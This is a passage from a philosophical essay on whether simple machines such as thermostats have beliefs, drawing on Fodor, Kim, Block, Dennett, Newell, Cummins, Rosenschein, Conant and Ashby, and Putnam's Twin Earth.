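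We also have a reason to choose the coarse beliefs. The furnace responds the same way to 288 counts and 289, so the difference between them doesn't help explain whether it lights. If the thermostat also displayed the temperature to a sixteenth of a degree, the difference would change the display, and we would have a reason to ascribe finer beliefs. Bechtel and Mundale are right that classifications serve purposes, but once we decide to explain the furnace's switching, we can't also choose which sensor readings to group together.

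In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block takes from Jaegwon Kim the point that things made of different materials can still share a physical property. Wood, metal and glass at the same temperature differ in structure, but their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy. Our three sensors share an even simpler property, because in a cold room each of them is itself below 19 °C. But Block asks for a property that all the realizers have and nothing else does, and a teaspoon in the same room is also below 19 °C, though nobody thinks it believes anything.

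### How much can we learn from one thermostat about another?

Kim also objects that the higher-level state is present exactly when one of the physical states on Fodor's list is. Fodor says those states are too varied to form a kind in physics, and Kim sees no reason why the higher-level state should be a better kind than the list. If the realizers are as varied as Fodor says, what we learn from one should tell us little about the others, and the higher-level state will support few laws.

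Kim is right for most facts about thermostats. If we test a hundred thermostats with bimetallic strips and find that their contacts burn with use, we have learned nothing about thermostats with thermistors. But if we find that turning up the dial in a cool room starts the heat, we can expect the same of the next thermostat, whatever is inside it, because manufacturers design every model to do this and customers return the ones that don't. Thermostats as a class support only a few generalizations, and these are the ones we rely on when we ascribe beliefs to them.

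In reply to Kim, Fodor asked why there is anything except physics, a question Barry Loewer (2009) used as the title of a paper. For thermostats, the answer is that people wanted warm rooms and didn't much care how they got them. Minds weren't manufactured, so a defender of Fodor would need another explanation for them, perhaps natural selection or learning.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realization is as common as philosophers have assumed. They count a case only if the realizers differ in a way that is relevant to how they do the job. Two strips made of different alloys wouldn't count, because both bend for the same reason. A strip and a thermistor should count, since the strip moves a contact by expanding and the thermistor alters a current. It is less clear whether a thermistor and a digital sensor count. Both produce electrical signals that another circuit compares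 with a limit, so a strict judge might say that our three thermostats have only two mechanisms.

The higher-level states must also really be the same. Experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could apparently still see. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports Shapiro's objections that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that the rewired area had developed some of the anatomy of a visual area. Likewise, if the electrician's new sensor switched the heat on at 17 °C, it would be hard to argue that the thermostat still had its old belief.

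### When the sensors fail

Our three thermostats agree only while they are working properly. Each can go wrong in ways that the others can't:

- If someone knocks the strip so that its end sits 0.1 mm too far to the warm side, both limits drop by a degree, and the heat comes on at 18 °C and goes off at 20 °C.
- If the thermistor ages and its resistance rises by 5 percent, the limits move up to about 20.1 and 22.1 °C. If its wire breaks, the resistance becomes effectively infinite, which the circuit treats as extreme cold, and the heat stays on.
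- The digital sensor stores its count in binary, as a sum of powers of two. Suppose the digit worth 64 sticks at zero. At 19 °C the count doesn't use that digit and is correct. At 20 °C it should be 320, or 256 plus 64, but the sensor reports 256, which means 16 °C. A furnace that is already on will keep burning until the room reaches 24 °C, where the correct count is 256 plus 128.

In a room at 23 °C, the thermostat with the bent strip takes the room to be too hot, the one with the broken wire takes it to be too cold, and the one with the faulty digit reads 19 °C. We could not have predicted these results from any generalization about thermostats' beliefs.

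Fodor thinks the laws of the higher-level sciences nearly always have such exceptions, and that we explain them by going down a level. We could avoid exceptions by treating each mechanism as a separate kind, but then we could say nothing general about thermostats. Woodward similarly allows for a few rare cases where the details matter, even though they are irrelevant in almost all others.

Different faults can break different connections. A bad sensor can make the thermostat's belief false, but the belief still controls the furnace. If the strip's contacts are dirty, the furnace won't light even when the belief is true. The strip's position and the belief are the same as they would be with clean contacts, so the state of the contacts, which we had treated as irrelevant, determines whether the furnace lights.

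### Block's dilemma

The belief may be whatever state has the right causes and effects, rather than a particular physical state. This is functionalism, which generally identifies mental states by their causal relations to inputs, outputs and one another. Block illustrates a simple version with a two-state machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In the first state, a dime gets a Coke, while a nickel gets nothing and puts the machine into the second state. In the second, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. One might call the states "dime-desire" and "nickel-desire", although Block notes that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine wants anything. The description doesn't specify what the two states are made of.

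If a belief is identified by its functional role, whether it stays the same when the sensor is replaced depends on how specifically that role is defined. Block calls a theory "liberal" if it ascribes mental states to things that have none, and "chauvinist" if it denies them to things that have them. He doubts that functionalism can avoid both problems.

If we describe inputs and outputs only by number, a wealthy sheik could rearrange Bolivia's finances until the country's credits, debits and growth rates stood in the same relations as his own inputs, outputs and mental states. Block takes it as given that this wouldn't give the Bolivian economy a mind. The same problem arises for the thermostat. In a toilet cistern, a float opens a valve when the water is low and closes it when the water is high. If the belief that the room is too cold is just the state that a low input causes and that turns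 something on, the cistern has that belief too.

More specific descriptions exclude too much. If the input has to be a movement in millimetres, a machine with a thermistor or a digital sensor can't have the belief. If the inputs and outputs of a mind have to be nerve impulses, no machine can have one, and if they have to be movements of arms and legs, no snake can. Specifying the inner workings can also exclude too much. Block imagines Martians who enjoy our films and read our philosophy journals but whose underlying psychology works quite differently from ours. It would be chauvinism to deny that they think.

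Block also argues that no physical description of the inputs and outputs will be exactly right. A badly burned patient might communicate only by thinking exciting or dull thoughts, which others read from the brain's electrical activity as dots and dashes of Morse code. The brain would then be part of the output device. So if mental states have no single physical description, outputs don't either. Block claims only that functionalists now have to show how a suitable description is possible, not that this argument refutes functionalism.

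Functionalists might not need a single description of a belief that fits every believer. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* separates what makes something a psychological state at all from what makes it a particular type, such as belief. We could then define human beliefs by their detailed relations to other human states, and Martian beliefs by their relations to other Martian states. This helps with Martians but less with thermostats, because we wanted to say that different machines have the same belief.

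A middle course that works for thermostats is to require that the state occur when the device registers air below the lower limit, and that it turn on the heating. All three sensors qualify, and the cistern doesn't. But this requirement refers to the air and the heating, so the belief no longer depends only on what happens inside the machine.

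## Must the belief be stored somewhere in the machine?

Suppose two programmers each write software for the digital thermostat. In the first program, a count below 304 puts a 1 in a memory cell labelled TOO_COLD, and the furnace comes on whenever that cell holds a 1. In the second, a count below 304 turns on the furnace directly. The first thermostat has an explicit representation that the room is too cold, meaning a distinct part or state that carries this content. The second heats the room in the same way but has no such part or state. If a machine can have a belief only by storing it, perhaps only the first thermostat believes that the room is too cold.

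### The queen that comes out early

Fodor thought that beliefs have to be stored, at least when they cause behaviour. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he proposed that people think in an inner code with its own vocabulary and grammar. On his view, having a belief is "being in some computational relation to an internal representation" (quoted in Dennett's 1991 *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*). Philosophers often picture this relation as a "belief box". A sentence of the inner code is in the box if perception and reasoning can put it there and the person uses it to work out what to do.

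Dennett (1977), in *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought*, a review he later reprinted as "A Cure for the Common Code?", objected with a chess example. The designer of one chess program had said of a rival program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations of many things, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

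In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor (1987) recognized that Dennett's program was supposed to be acting on its belief already, not just able to form it if asked. He replied that there is "no intentional causation without explicit representation", meaning that a belief can cause something in virtue of its content only if the system explicitly represents that content. This principle doesn't require explicit representation for beliefs that aren't causing anything. Most people believe that lions don't eat with knives and forks, though few have ever thought about it, and we can treat such beliefs as consequences of the ones they have stored.

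The standard defence of this position, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, separates a program's data from the rules that operate on them. The data must be explicit, because the rules have nothing else to work on. The rules can be implicit, and some must be, since a machine that had to look up every rule before applying it would never start. People likewise infer Q from "P" and "if P then Q" without first consulting a statement of the rule. The chess program explicitly represents the board and the pieces, but its tendency to move its queen early results from its rules.

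This defence keeps Fodor's theory intact, but it implies that the designer was speaking loosely, and Dennett's supporters can ask why we should think so. Programmers can often put the same information in either place. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) recalls a controversy in artificial intelligence over whether to represent knowledge as procedures or as statements, which ended when everyone decided that the choice depended on what was convenient for the program. It would be odd if a programmer's convenience determined what a machine believed.

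Storage isn't sufficient for belief either. When a computer multiplies two numbers, it manipulates long strings of ones and zeros, and nobody wants to say that it has a belief for each string. Fodor's defenders agree, and require the representation to stand in the right relation to the whole system. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, suspected that psychologists might discover inner states that have content and cause behaviour but are too unlike ordinary beliefs to vindicate our talk of belief. He still thought Fodor's bold proposal worth pursuing, because biologists had learned a great deal by treating genes as simple units written in DNA, even though the molecular details turned out to be messier.

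### Having a rule and following it

Cummins agreed with Dennett that we can usefully describe a system by information it nowhere represents, but he wanted to know how the system came to have that information. He first set aside the uninteresting case in which a program contains no mention of early queen moves but constructs the goal as it runs, for instance because one of its rules is to deploy whichever piece it currently rates highest. Such a program does represent the goal, but only at certain times during the run.

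In a more interesting case, the program searches for a move one piece at a time, from the lowest rated piece to the highest, and goes to the next piece whenever it finds no acceptable move. Its designer tuned the scoring for the middle of the game and so rewarded aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive enough to score well, so the program soon gets to the queen. The tendency to bring the queen out early lies in the order of the program's steps. Thermostats carry information in this way too. If the heat is on at 20 °C, the last limit the room crossed was the lower one, but no part of the thermostat records this as a fact about the past.

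The tendency to bring the queen out might also lie partly outside the program. Cummins imagines a program whose tactics for controlling the centre of the board can be frustrated by good opponents, until only the queen can protect its knights. Against a weak player, the program might not bring its queen out. Cummins thinks it misleading to say that the program wants its queen out, since this is really what the opponent wants.

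Finally, the program might include the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Even then, Cummins denies that the chess-playing system believes it should deploy its queen early, though the programmer believes this. The system executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule that it should stretch when pulled. The system does represent the positions of the pieces, and it can use those representations as premises and correct them. Cummins thinks both abilities are necessary for belief, and the system can't use the queen instruction as a premise or correct it.

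His example of a repair program shows why the difference matters. Most people know that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged, and infer from this that they should check the plug. An expert just checks the plug. A system that reasons from the fact will be slower than one that follows the expert's rule, and will make different mistakes. So if we observe enough of a system's behaviour, we can sometimes tell whether it stores a fact or follows a rule. Dennett's designer only needed to predict the next few moves, but someone who wanted to know whether the program would stop bringing out its queen after losing fifty games would need to know which of Cummins's cases it was.

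Neither thermostat passes Cummins's test. Both execute the rule "if the room is too cold, turn on the heat", but neither represents it. The first thermostat does store the content "too cold", but it can't combine this with anything else or check it against other evidence. The TOO_COLD memory cell would matter more if the manufacturer added a display, or a program that warned the owner about frozen pipes, because these could read the cell too. For now, the cell is used only to control the furnace, and a programmer tidying up the code might remove it without changing anything the family would notice.

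### Knowledge without a location

In *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1980) gave a reason to separate what a machine knows from what it stores. He said his colleagues had a fairly exact notion of representation but used "knowledge" informally for whatever a representation has.

Engineers describe programs in terms of data structures and the processes that read and change them. Newell called this the symbol level. He proposed another level directly above it, the knowledge level, which describes an agent only by its goals, knowledge and available actions. One law governs behaviour at this level, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

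Like Dennett's intentional stance, this predicts that a thermostat at 18 °C will light the furnace, whether or not the thermostat has a TOO_COLD cell.

Newell defines knowledge, without mentioning storage, as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. Someone can predict the agent's behaviour without a theory of how it works, by taking on its goals, looking at the same surroundings and working out what they would do themselves. The agent must contain something that makes it behave as if it had the knowledge, but Newell says no physical structure in it is the knowledge.

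His main argument for this is that there is no definite end to what an agent can know. A chess player looking at a position can tell whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on. A table of all these facts would have to be infinite, so the player has a finite structure and processes that extract facts from it as needed. Newell sums this up in the slogan that representation equals knowledge plus access, where access takes time and effort.

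The argument doesn't apply to thermostats, since McCarthy's thermostat has very few beliefs. Newell allows for agents with finite knowledge, though he says they would be "extraordinarily limited". For a thermostat, then, the case against requiring storage depends only on Newell's definition, which a defender of Fodor can reject.

Newell also admits that knowledge-level descriptions are "radically" incomplete. If two actions would both achieve a goal, the principle of rationality doesn't determine which one the agent will take. The same is true of our thermostat at 20 °C, where the heat may be on or off. Newell's own example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a rival whom he will marry. We could know everything the princess knows and wants without being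 able to work out which door she chose.

The principle also implies that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, but no one does. Newell replies that the description is an approximation. It is good for predicting that someone can find their own bedroom, but poor for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. Where it fails, we add details from the symbol level.

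### Is the knowledge level really there?

Newell insists that the knowledge level, though only approximate, exists independently of the observer. His argument relies on a difference between levels and ordinary abstraction. We can describe any object by its mass alone, but we can describe a tangle of wires as a logic circuit only if it behaves like one, and most don't. So we learn something about a system when we find that it can be described at a given level. Newell thought that he and Dennett were trying to characterize the same class of systems, but that Dennett made the levels depend on the observer. He also found many of his own points in McCarthy's paper on ascribing mental qualities, though not the claim that there is a new level.

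In *Is there an Autonomous 'Knowledge Level'?*, Dennett (1986) questioned whether the knowledge level is autonomous. When we describe a thermostat at 20 °C or a person trying to remember a telephone number at this level, we have to keep going back to the level below, which we don't have to do when we describe a program. Dennett could accept everything Newell says about prediction without adding another layer to the machine. He could conclude that we have a useful strategy, which works to the extent that the system's design makes it act rationally.

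Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, defend Newell by reading him as a pragmatist, for whom the reality of a general concept is tied to its practical effects. On this reading, the knowledge level is real in some contexts but not in others. For example, whether a person can answer a question depends on whether they know the answer, but how long they take depends on how they retrieve it. This view fits thermostats well, since "it knows the room is cold" explains why the furnace is lit when the system is working, but not when a short circuit has lit it.

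Newell's realism creates a difficulty for McCarthy's claim, however. Newell places the knowledge level directly above the symbol level, and says that systems at each level are a special class of those at the level below. A metal coil has no data structures, so on a strict reading the digital thermostat has a knowledge level and the old coil thermostat doesn't. The two therefore can't share a belief at that level. If we rely only on Newell's definition of knowledge, both thermostats qualify. He gives this looser reading some support by allowing quite simple components to be described as agents. He says the description can still be a good approximation because the designer has limited the component's goals and surroundings, which is true of a thermostat.

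### What a state carries

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed a theory of machine knowledge, called "situated automata", that doesn't need a symbol level. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) proposed to analyse knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. A machine in state s knows p if p holds in every possible situation in which the machine is in s. Rosenschein contrasted this with the usual view in the field, on which a machine knows a fact if it has stored a sentence that expresses the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences.

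Logic is still involved, but only the designer uses it. An online survey, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, describes a program called RULER that takes in statements such as these:

- whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining;
- whenever it is raining, the ground is wet;
- if the ground is wet, it stays wet until the sun comes out.

The designer also specifies what an output should mean, for example that the ground is wet whenever a certain bit is on. RULER then produces a circuit whose output has this meaning. A companion program, GAPPS, produces circuits for action from a goal and rules for achieving goals. The finished circuit contains no sentences about rain, yet it knows that the ground is wet, even after the rain has stopped. Kaelbling (1993), in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, argues that symbolic representations are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, though she says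 the theory also identifies cases where they are preferable.

Suppose temperatures are whole degrees, so that "below 19" means 18 or less. A thermostat is in its "cold" state when its sensor reads 18 or less. If the sensor is never wrong, the room is at most 18 degrees in every situation where the thermostat is in this state, so by the definition, the thermostat in this state knows that the room is at most 18 degrees.

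Now suppose the sensor can be off by one degree either way. A reading of 18 is possible in a room at 17, 18 or 19. The thermostat in its cold state therefore knows only that the room is at most 19. The other states change too:

| Sensor reading | Known with no error | Known with error up to 1 | Belief ascribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or less | at most 18 | at most 19 | too cold |
| 19 to 21 | 19 to 21 | 18 to 22 | OK |
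| 22 or more | at least 22 | at least 21 | too hot |

If an electrician replaces the worse sensor with the better one, the thermostat's knowledge changes in every row, but the beliefs we ascribe to it don't. The information a thermostat carries depends on how good its sensor is, so that information isn't what McCarthy noticed staying constant.

The thermostat with the worse sensor doesn't even know that the room is too cold, since the room might be at 19 degrees. We would still say that it believes the room is too cold, and that at 19 degrees this belief is false. Knowledge in Rosenschein's sense can never be false, so on his theory a thermostat with a less accurate sensor has weaker knowledge, where we would say it makes more mistakes. McCarthy's ascriptions are useful to someone repairing a heating system largely because they include mistaken beliefs, so Rosenschein's theory can't simply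 replace them.

The definition also counts a great deal as knowledge. Under it, a machine knows everything that is true in every possible situation, including all of mathematics, and everything that follows from its other knowledge. A teaspoon that has contracted to a certain length knows that the air around it has been cold. The theory still shows that a state can carry precise information about a room without containing anything like a sentence. It also leaves less to choose than McCarthy's belief predicate does, since the machine's knowledge is fixed once we have decided which situations are possible.

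### Does a governor represent speed?

The teaspoon and the thermostat both carry information about temperature, but only the thermostat uses it. Philosophers have argued over whether using information this way counts as representing something, and their main example is James Watt's centrifugal governor, from the late eighteenth century.

James Watt's governor kept a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turned an upright spindle that carried two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on its end. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards, and a linkage partly closed the valve that let in steam. When the engine slowed down, the arms dropped and the valve opened.

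Tim van Gelder (1995), in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, compared this with a governor that a programmer might design. The programmer's version would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a change in the steam valve, make the change and start again. Watt's governor does none of this in steps. Its behaviour follows an equation for the angle θ between the arms and the spindle:

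d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the speed of the engine, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms and r a friction constant. The first term on the right represents the outward push on the arms, the second the downward pull of gravity and the third the friction that slows them.

Van Gelder denied that the angle represents the engine's speed. The two correspond only when the arms have settled, which happens when cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, the angle settles at about 44 degrees if the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees if it turns 60 times. But if the engine suddenly speeds up from the first rate to the second, the arms take time to rise, so at first the angle is still about 44 degrees. The angle and the speed also affect each other at the same time. Van Gelder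 thought that this mutual influence was too subtle for the notion of representation to capture, and that the equation explains the governor without it.

William Bechtel (1998) replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the angle of the arms does represent the speed of the flywheel. On his account, one thing represents another if some process uses the first to stand in for the second. The valve is connected to the flywheel only through the arms, and it regulates the engine successfully because the angle of the arms stands in for the flywheel's speed. We would have to explain this to someone who didn't understand how the governor worked.

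Bechtel seems right about the governor. The equation describes how the arms move, but an engineer who wanted to replace them with an electronic speedometer would need to know what they were for. The delay isn't a serious problem either, since a thermometer also lags behind the air temperature and we don't deny that it represents it. But Bechtel's conclusion is modest. By his standard, the coil in a thermostat represents the temperature, but it needn't represent that the room is too cold. Nothing in the governor distinguishes "too fast" from "slightly faster than before", because the valve just closes further as the arms rise. It is therefore easier to find an explicit representation of a quantity in a simple machine than one of what we say the machine believes.

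### What every good regulator must have

A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, appears to settle the matter for all such devices. It comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title's claim is true, a good thermostat must contain a model of the room.

Their proof concerns a system in some state s, a regulator that responds with an action r, and an outcome z that depends on both. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy:

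H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

H is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

Suppose that when the system is in state s, the regulator sometimes does one thing and sometimes another, with different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common. So the best regulator gets only one outcome from each state, though it may still have two ways of getting it. For example, a heating system might toss a coin on cold days to choose between a gas burner and an electric heater that warm the house equally well. The coin toss is a needless complication, so the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in a given state. Its action is then a function of the system's state, r = h(s).

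This function is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model. The theorem doesn't imply that the regulator stores anything, predicts anything or keeps track of the system over time, and it doesn't specify how the regulator gets information about the system's state. The function may even be constant. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees all year, a regulator that never does anything is as good as possible, and it counts as a model of the cellar. A regulator can also be "good" without producing a result anyone would like, since one that held a living room at exactly 5 degrees would have an entropy of zero.

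*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo et al., 2025) proves that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This is a richer notion of a model than Conant and Ashby's, and the theorem covers a wider range of systems, including agents that regulate their own internal state. But the observer is essential to the theory and imposes the model from outside, so the model isn't simply a property of the machine.

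The beliefs may also be trivial, so the new theorem covers machines that do well without any apparent model. If a heater with no sensor always burns at one low setting, and this happens to be enough for the house, we can interpret the heater as always believing that the house is in a condition where the low setting is enough. It never learns anything that would change this belief. The theorem guarantees that we can ascribe beliefs to a successful regulator, but it gives no reason to expect them to be stored inside it.

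### Stored beliefs in people

Philosophers still disagree about whether even human beliefs have to be stored. Eric Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason roughly as we expect of someone who believes it. If Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge, she will go there when she wants one, be surprised if she finds none, and infer that she needn't go to the shop. Having these dispositions is enough for her to have the belief, whatever in her brain produces them. Schwitzgebel can also allow for people who only half believe something, such as someone who is gradually forgetting an old roommate's surname, whereas we might expect a stored sentence to be either present or absent.

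Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2018) criticise this view in *Against Dispositionalism*. They argue that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that psychologists should identify these relations by studying how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. On their account, the stored representation explains why Sydney has all these dispositions at once and loses them together when someone tells her that the beer is gone. It also lets them explain inconsistency. If memory keeps information in separate fragments, a person can store two contradictory beliefs and never bring them together.

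Their argument for storage depends on evidence about human memory, and a thermostat has little that such evidence could apply to. The first programmer's thermostat does have a place for the belief that the room is too cold. But the next sensor reading overwrites that belief, so it never has to persist without the sensor's support or compete with another belief.

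## What happens to the belief when the same device is connected to something else?

The memory cell in the first programmer's thermostat has the label TOO_COLD because the programmer knew where the numbers would come from. Nothing in the program depends on that source. If a plumber takes the control unit off the wall and connects it to a water tank, the same cell will hold a 1 whenever the tank is low, and the label will be wrong.

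### One control unit, three jobs

Apart from its sensor and furnace, the digital thermostat has a control unit that receives a count. The unit turns its output on when the count is below 304, turns it off when the count is above 336, and otherwise leaves it as it was. At home, the count comes from a temperature sensor that gives 16 counts per degree. With a gauge that gives two counts per litre, the same unit could keep a tank between 152 and 168 litres. With a speedometer that gives four counts per km/h, it could keep a train between 76 and 84 km/h.

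| Source of the count | What the output turns on | What a count of 288 comes from | Belief we would ascribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| thermometer in a room | furnace | 18 °C | the room is too cold |
| gauge in a tank | inlet valve | 144 litres | the tank is too empty |
| speedometer on a train | motor | 72 km/h | the train is too slow |

The tank and the train are examples from Dennett's *True Believers*. Dennett first grants the thermostat its half-dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, then removes most of their content because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. It is left believing that "the A is too F", or too G, and that it should do K if it wants to change this. The letters are placeholders that are filled in by connecting the unit to a thermometer and a boiler, but Dennett considers this connection "too impoverished a link to the world" to give the unit's states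 any rich meaning.

McCarthy treated "The room is too cold" as a sentence of our language, not the machine's. Dennett's example shows that we couldn't tell which sentence to use by examining only the control unit.

The belief that the room is too cold stays the same when an electrician replaces the sensor, even though the mechanism changes, so no particular mechanism is necessary for it. Having the same mechanism isn't sufficient either, because the belief changes when the plumber reconnects the control unit. Reconnection also counts against identifying the belief by its role inside the machine. In both the house and the train, a low count produces a state that turns on the output, so the state's role inside the unit is the same.

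Dennett's example doesn't contradict McCarthy's claim about constancy. McCarthy compared all possible thermostats, and once the device regulates a tank we no longer call it a thermostat. His claim presupposes the connection to a room.

Whether the mechanism stays the same depends on what counts as part of the machine. It does if the machine is just the control unit. But if the sensor and the furnace are also parts, the plumber has built a different machine, and it would be no surprise if its beliefs were different too. A better test would move a whole device, including its sensor, to new surroundings.

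### A thermostat that is harder to reassign

Dennett then gives the thermostat more ways to learn the temperature: an eye that can recognize people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more to do. It chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

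The belief that the room is too cold used to have one cause, a low count, and one effect, turning on the boiler. Now it can also result from the sight of shivering people or from something the device hears, and it can be a premise in reasoning about whether to order more oil.

To use this device for another job, we would have to fill all the blanks at once. The original unit needs only some quantity that rises when its output is on. Suppose we add that turning on the output burns a fuel that dealers sell. A diesel train still fits, but a tank that fills by gravity from the mains doesn't. If we then add that people inside A huddle and shiver when A is too F, the train no longer fits, because passengers don't shiver when their train is too slow.

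Dennett also describes the device's internal states as embodying a formal system. A model of that system assigns things in the world to its symbols. The more we add to the device, the fewer models are equally satisfactory. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett credits McCarthy with making the same point by a comparison with cryptograms.

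A complex device also responds to being moved. If the count were 288 in both places, the original control unit would be in the same state after the plumber moved it to the tank. The improved device would detect water and no people, and go into a different state. So its state is compatible with only a few kinds of surroundings, and a change in its surroundings tends to change its state.

We should therefore be careful about what we conclude from the reconnected thermostat. We can learn little about the content of a simple device's states by looking inside it, but with a complex device we may be able to learn nearly everything. Even the improved thermostat, though, has beliefs about this boiler, and not an identical one next door, only because of where it is. Dennett says that the simple thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler "because it is fastened to the boiler". Similarly, if you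 believe that the boiler is on, your belief is about the one in your cellar.

### The coin detector in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes a device that moves with its sensor. His "two-bitser" is the part of an American soft-drink machine that accepts or rejects coins. When someone inserts a US quarter, it normally goes into a state he calls Q, which we can interpret as "a US quarter is here". It sometimes makes mistakes, and certain metal slugs also reliably put it into state Q.

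Between 1966 and 1984, Panama's quarter-balboa had the same weight, thickness, diameter and material as a US quarter, because American mints struck it from the same stock. A standard vending machine couldn't distinguish the two coins. If someone installs a two-bitser in Panama, it will accept the same objects as before for the same physical reasons, but we will count different acceptances as mistakes.

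| Object the device accepts | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | correct | mistake |
| quarter-balboa | mistake | correct |
| slug | mistake | mistake |

The laws of physics don't determine when state Q is a mistake. We could also interpret it as "a quarter, a quarter-balboa or a slug is here", and then it would be correct in all three cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because we can eliminate any error by adding another "or" to the content. Dennett answers that the device detects quarters, and not quarters or slugs, only because that is what its designers, builders, owners and users want it for.

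If a thermistor's wire breaks, the circuit registers extreme cold however warm the room is. We can still say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is too cold, because its job is to register the room's temperature. Its state can therefore be about the room without a working connection to it.

Dennett also considers when the meaning of the two-bitser's state changes. He follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains meaning by a thing's "proper function", roughly what someone made it for or what selection favoured it for. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose the two-bitser for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts there is already a correct detection, even if nobody has reset an internal counter that still includes ten years of American quarters. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones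 will once somebody sees that it is useful and puts it to work.

On this account, if a manager chose one two-bitser for use in Panama and a shipping clerk sent an identical one there by mistake, the two could accept identical coins while only the chosen device's state meant anything. Content of this kind can't explain why either device accepts the coin, since the manager's choice has no effect on how it works, but it does explain which coins the manager will want an engineer to stop the device from accepting.

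### Do minds have content of their own?

When Dennett raised a vending machine as an example in a discussion, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant. Fodor held that artefacts get their meaning from us, while our own mental states have "original" meaning, which doesn't come from anyone else's purposes. Dennett lists John Searle, Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke among those who share this view.

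Dennett imagines a planet with "schmorses", animals that only trained biologists with special equipment can distinguish from horses. Someone takes Jones, who grew up with horses, to this planet and shows him a schmorse. Jones might believe, falsely, that he is seeing a horse or, truly, that he is seeing a schmorse. Dennett's opponents think there is a fact about which of these he believes, even if it would be very hard to discover. Dennett thinks we should interpret Jones by the same rules as the two-bitser, and that where those rules support two answers equally well, there is no further fact about which is right.

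Dennett defends this by asking us to imagine that you want to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401, and you build a robot to protect it. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans for four centuries. Dennett's opponents say its states have only the meaning they derive from your purposes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes our bodies as survival machines for our genes. Dennett argues that if we are artefacts of natural selection, our thoughts have derived meaning too.

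An opponent could reply that genes have no purposes from which we could derive ours. Dennett agrees that genes are stupid and that natural selection represents nothing, but he thinks it can still favour a design for one reason and not another, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood and not for the rhythm of their beating. This lets him talk about functions without assuming a designer. It doesn't rule out that something else gives human thoughts their meaning, and Dennett says he can't hope to refute the opposing tradition in a single chapter.

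Dretske allowed that a machine might acquire original meaning by learning, though it couldn't have any when first built. McCarthy's climate controller, which learns what each member of a family likes, could therefore have original meaning that an ordinary thermostat lacks. Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between the learning period, when the state is still acquiring its meaning, and the period afterwards, when it can be mistaken. Dennett agreed that any such line would be arbitrary.

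Dennett and his opponents have no comparable dispute about simple machines. He expects them to let him say that the two-bitser's state changes meaning in Panama, since they regard all such talk as metaphor. They would presumably let us say the same about the reconnected thermostat.

### Twin Earth

Dennett calls Panama "the poor man's Twin-Earth", after a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam (1975). Twin Earth is just like Earth, with a replica of everyone, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is XYZ rather than H₂O. Nobody can tell the two liquids apart without a chemical analysis. When you think about water, you are thinking about H₂O, while your replica is thinking about XYZ, even though the two of you are identical molecule for molecule.

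If this is right, our thoughts have wide content, which depends partly on our surroundings or history. Narrow content depends only on what is inside the system, so physical duplicates always share it. The control unit in a house and the one on a train have different wide contents, but any narrow content they have must be the same.

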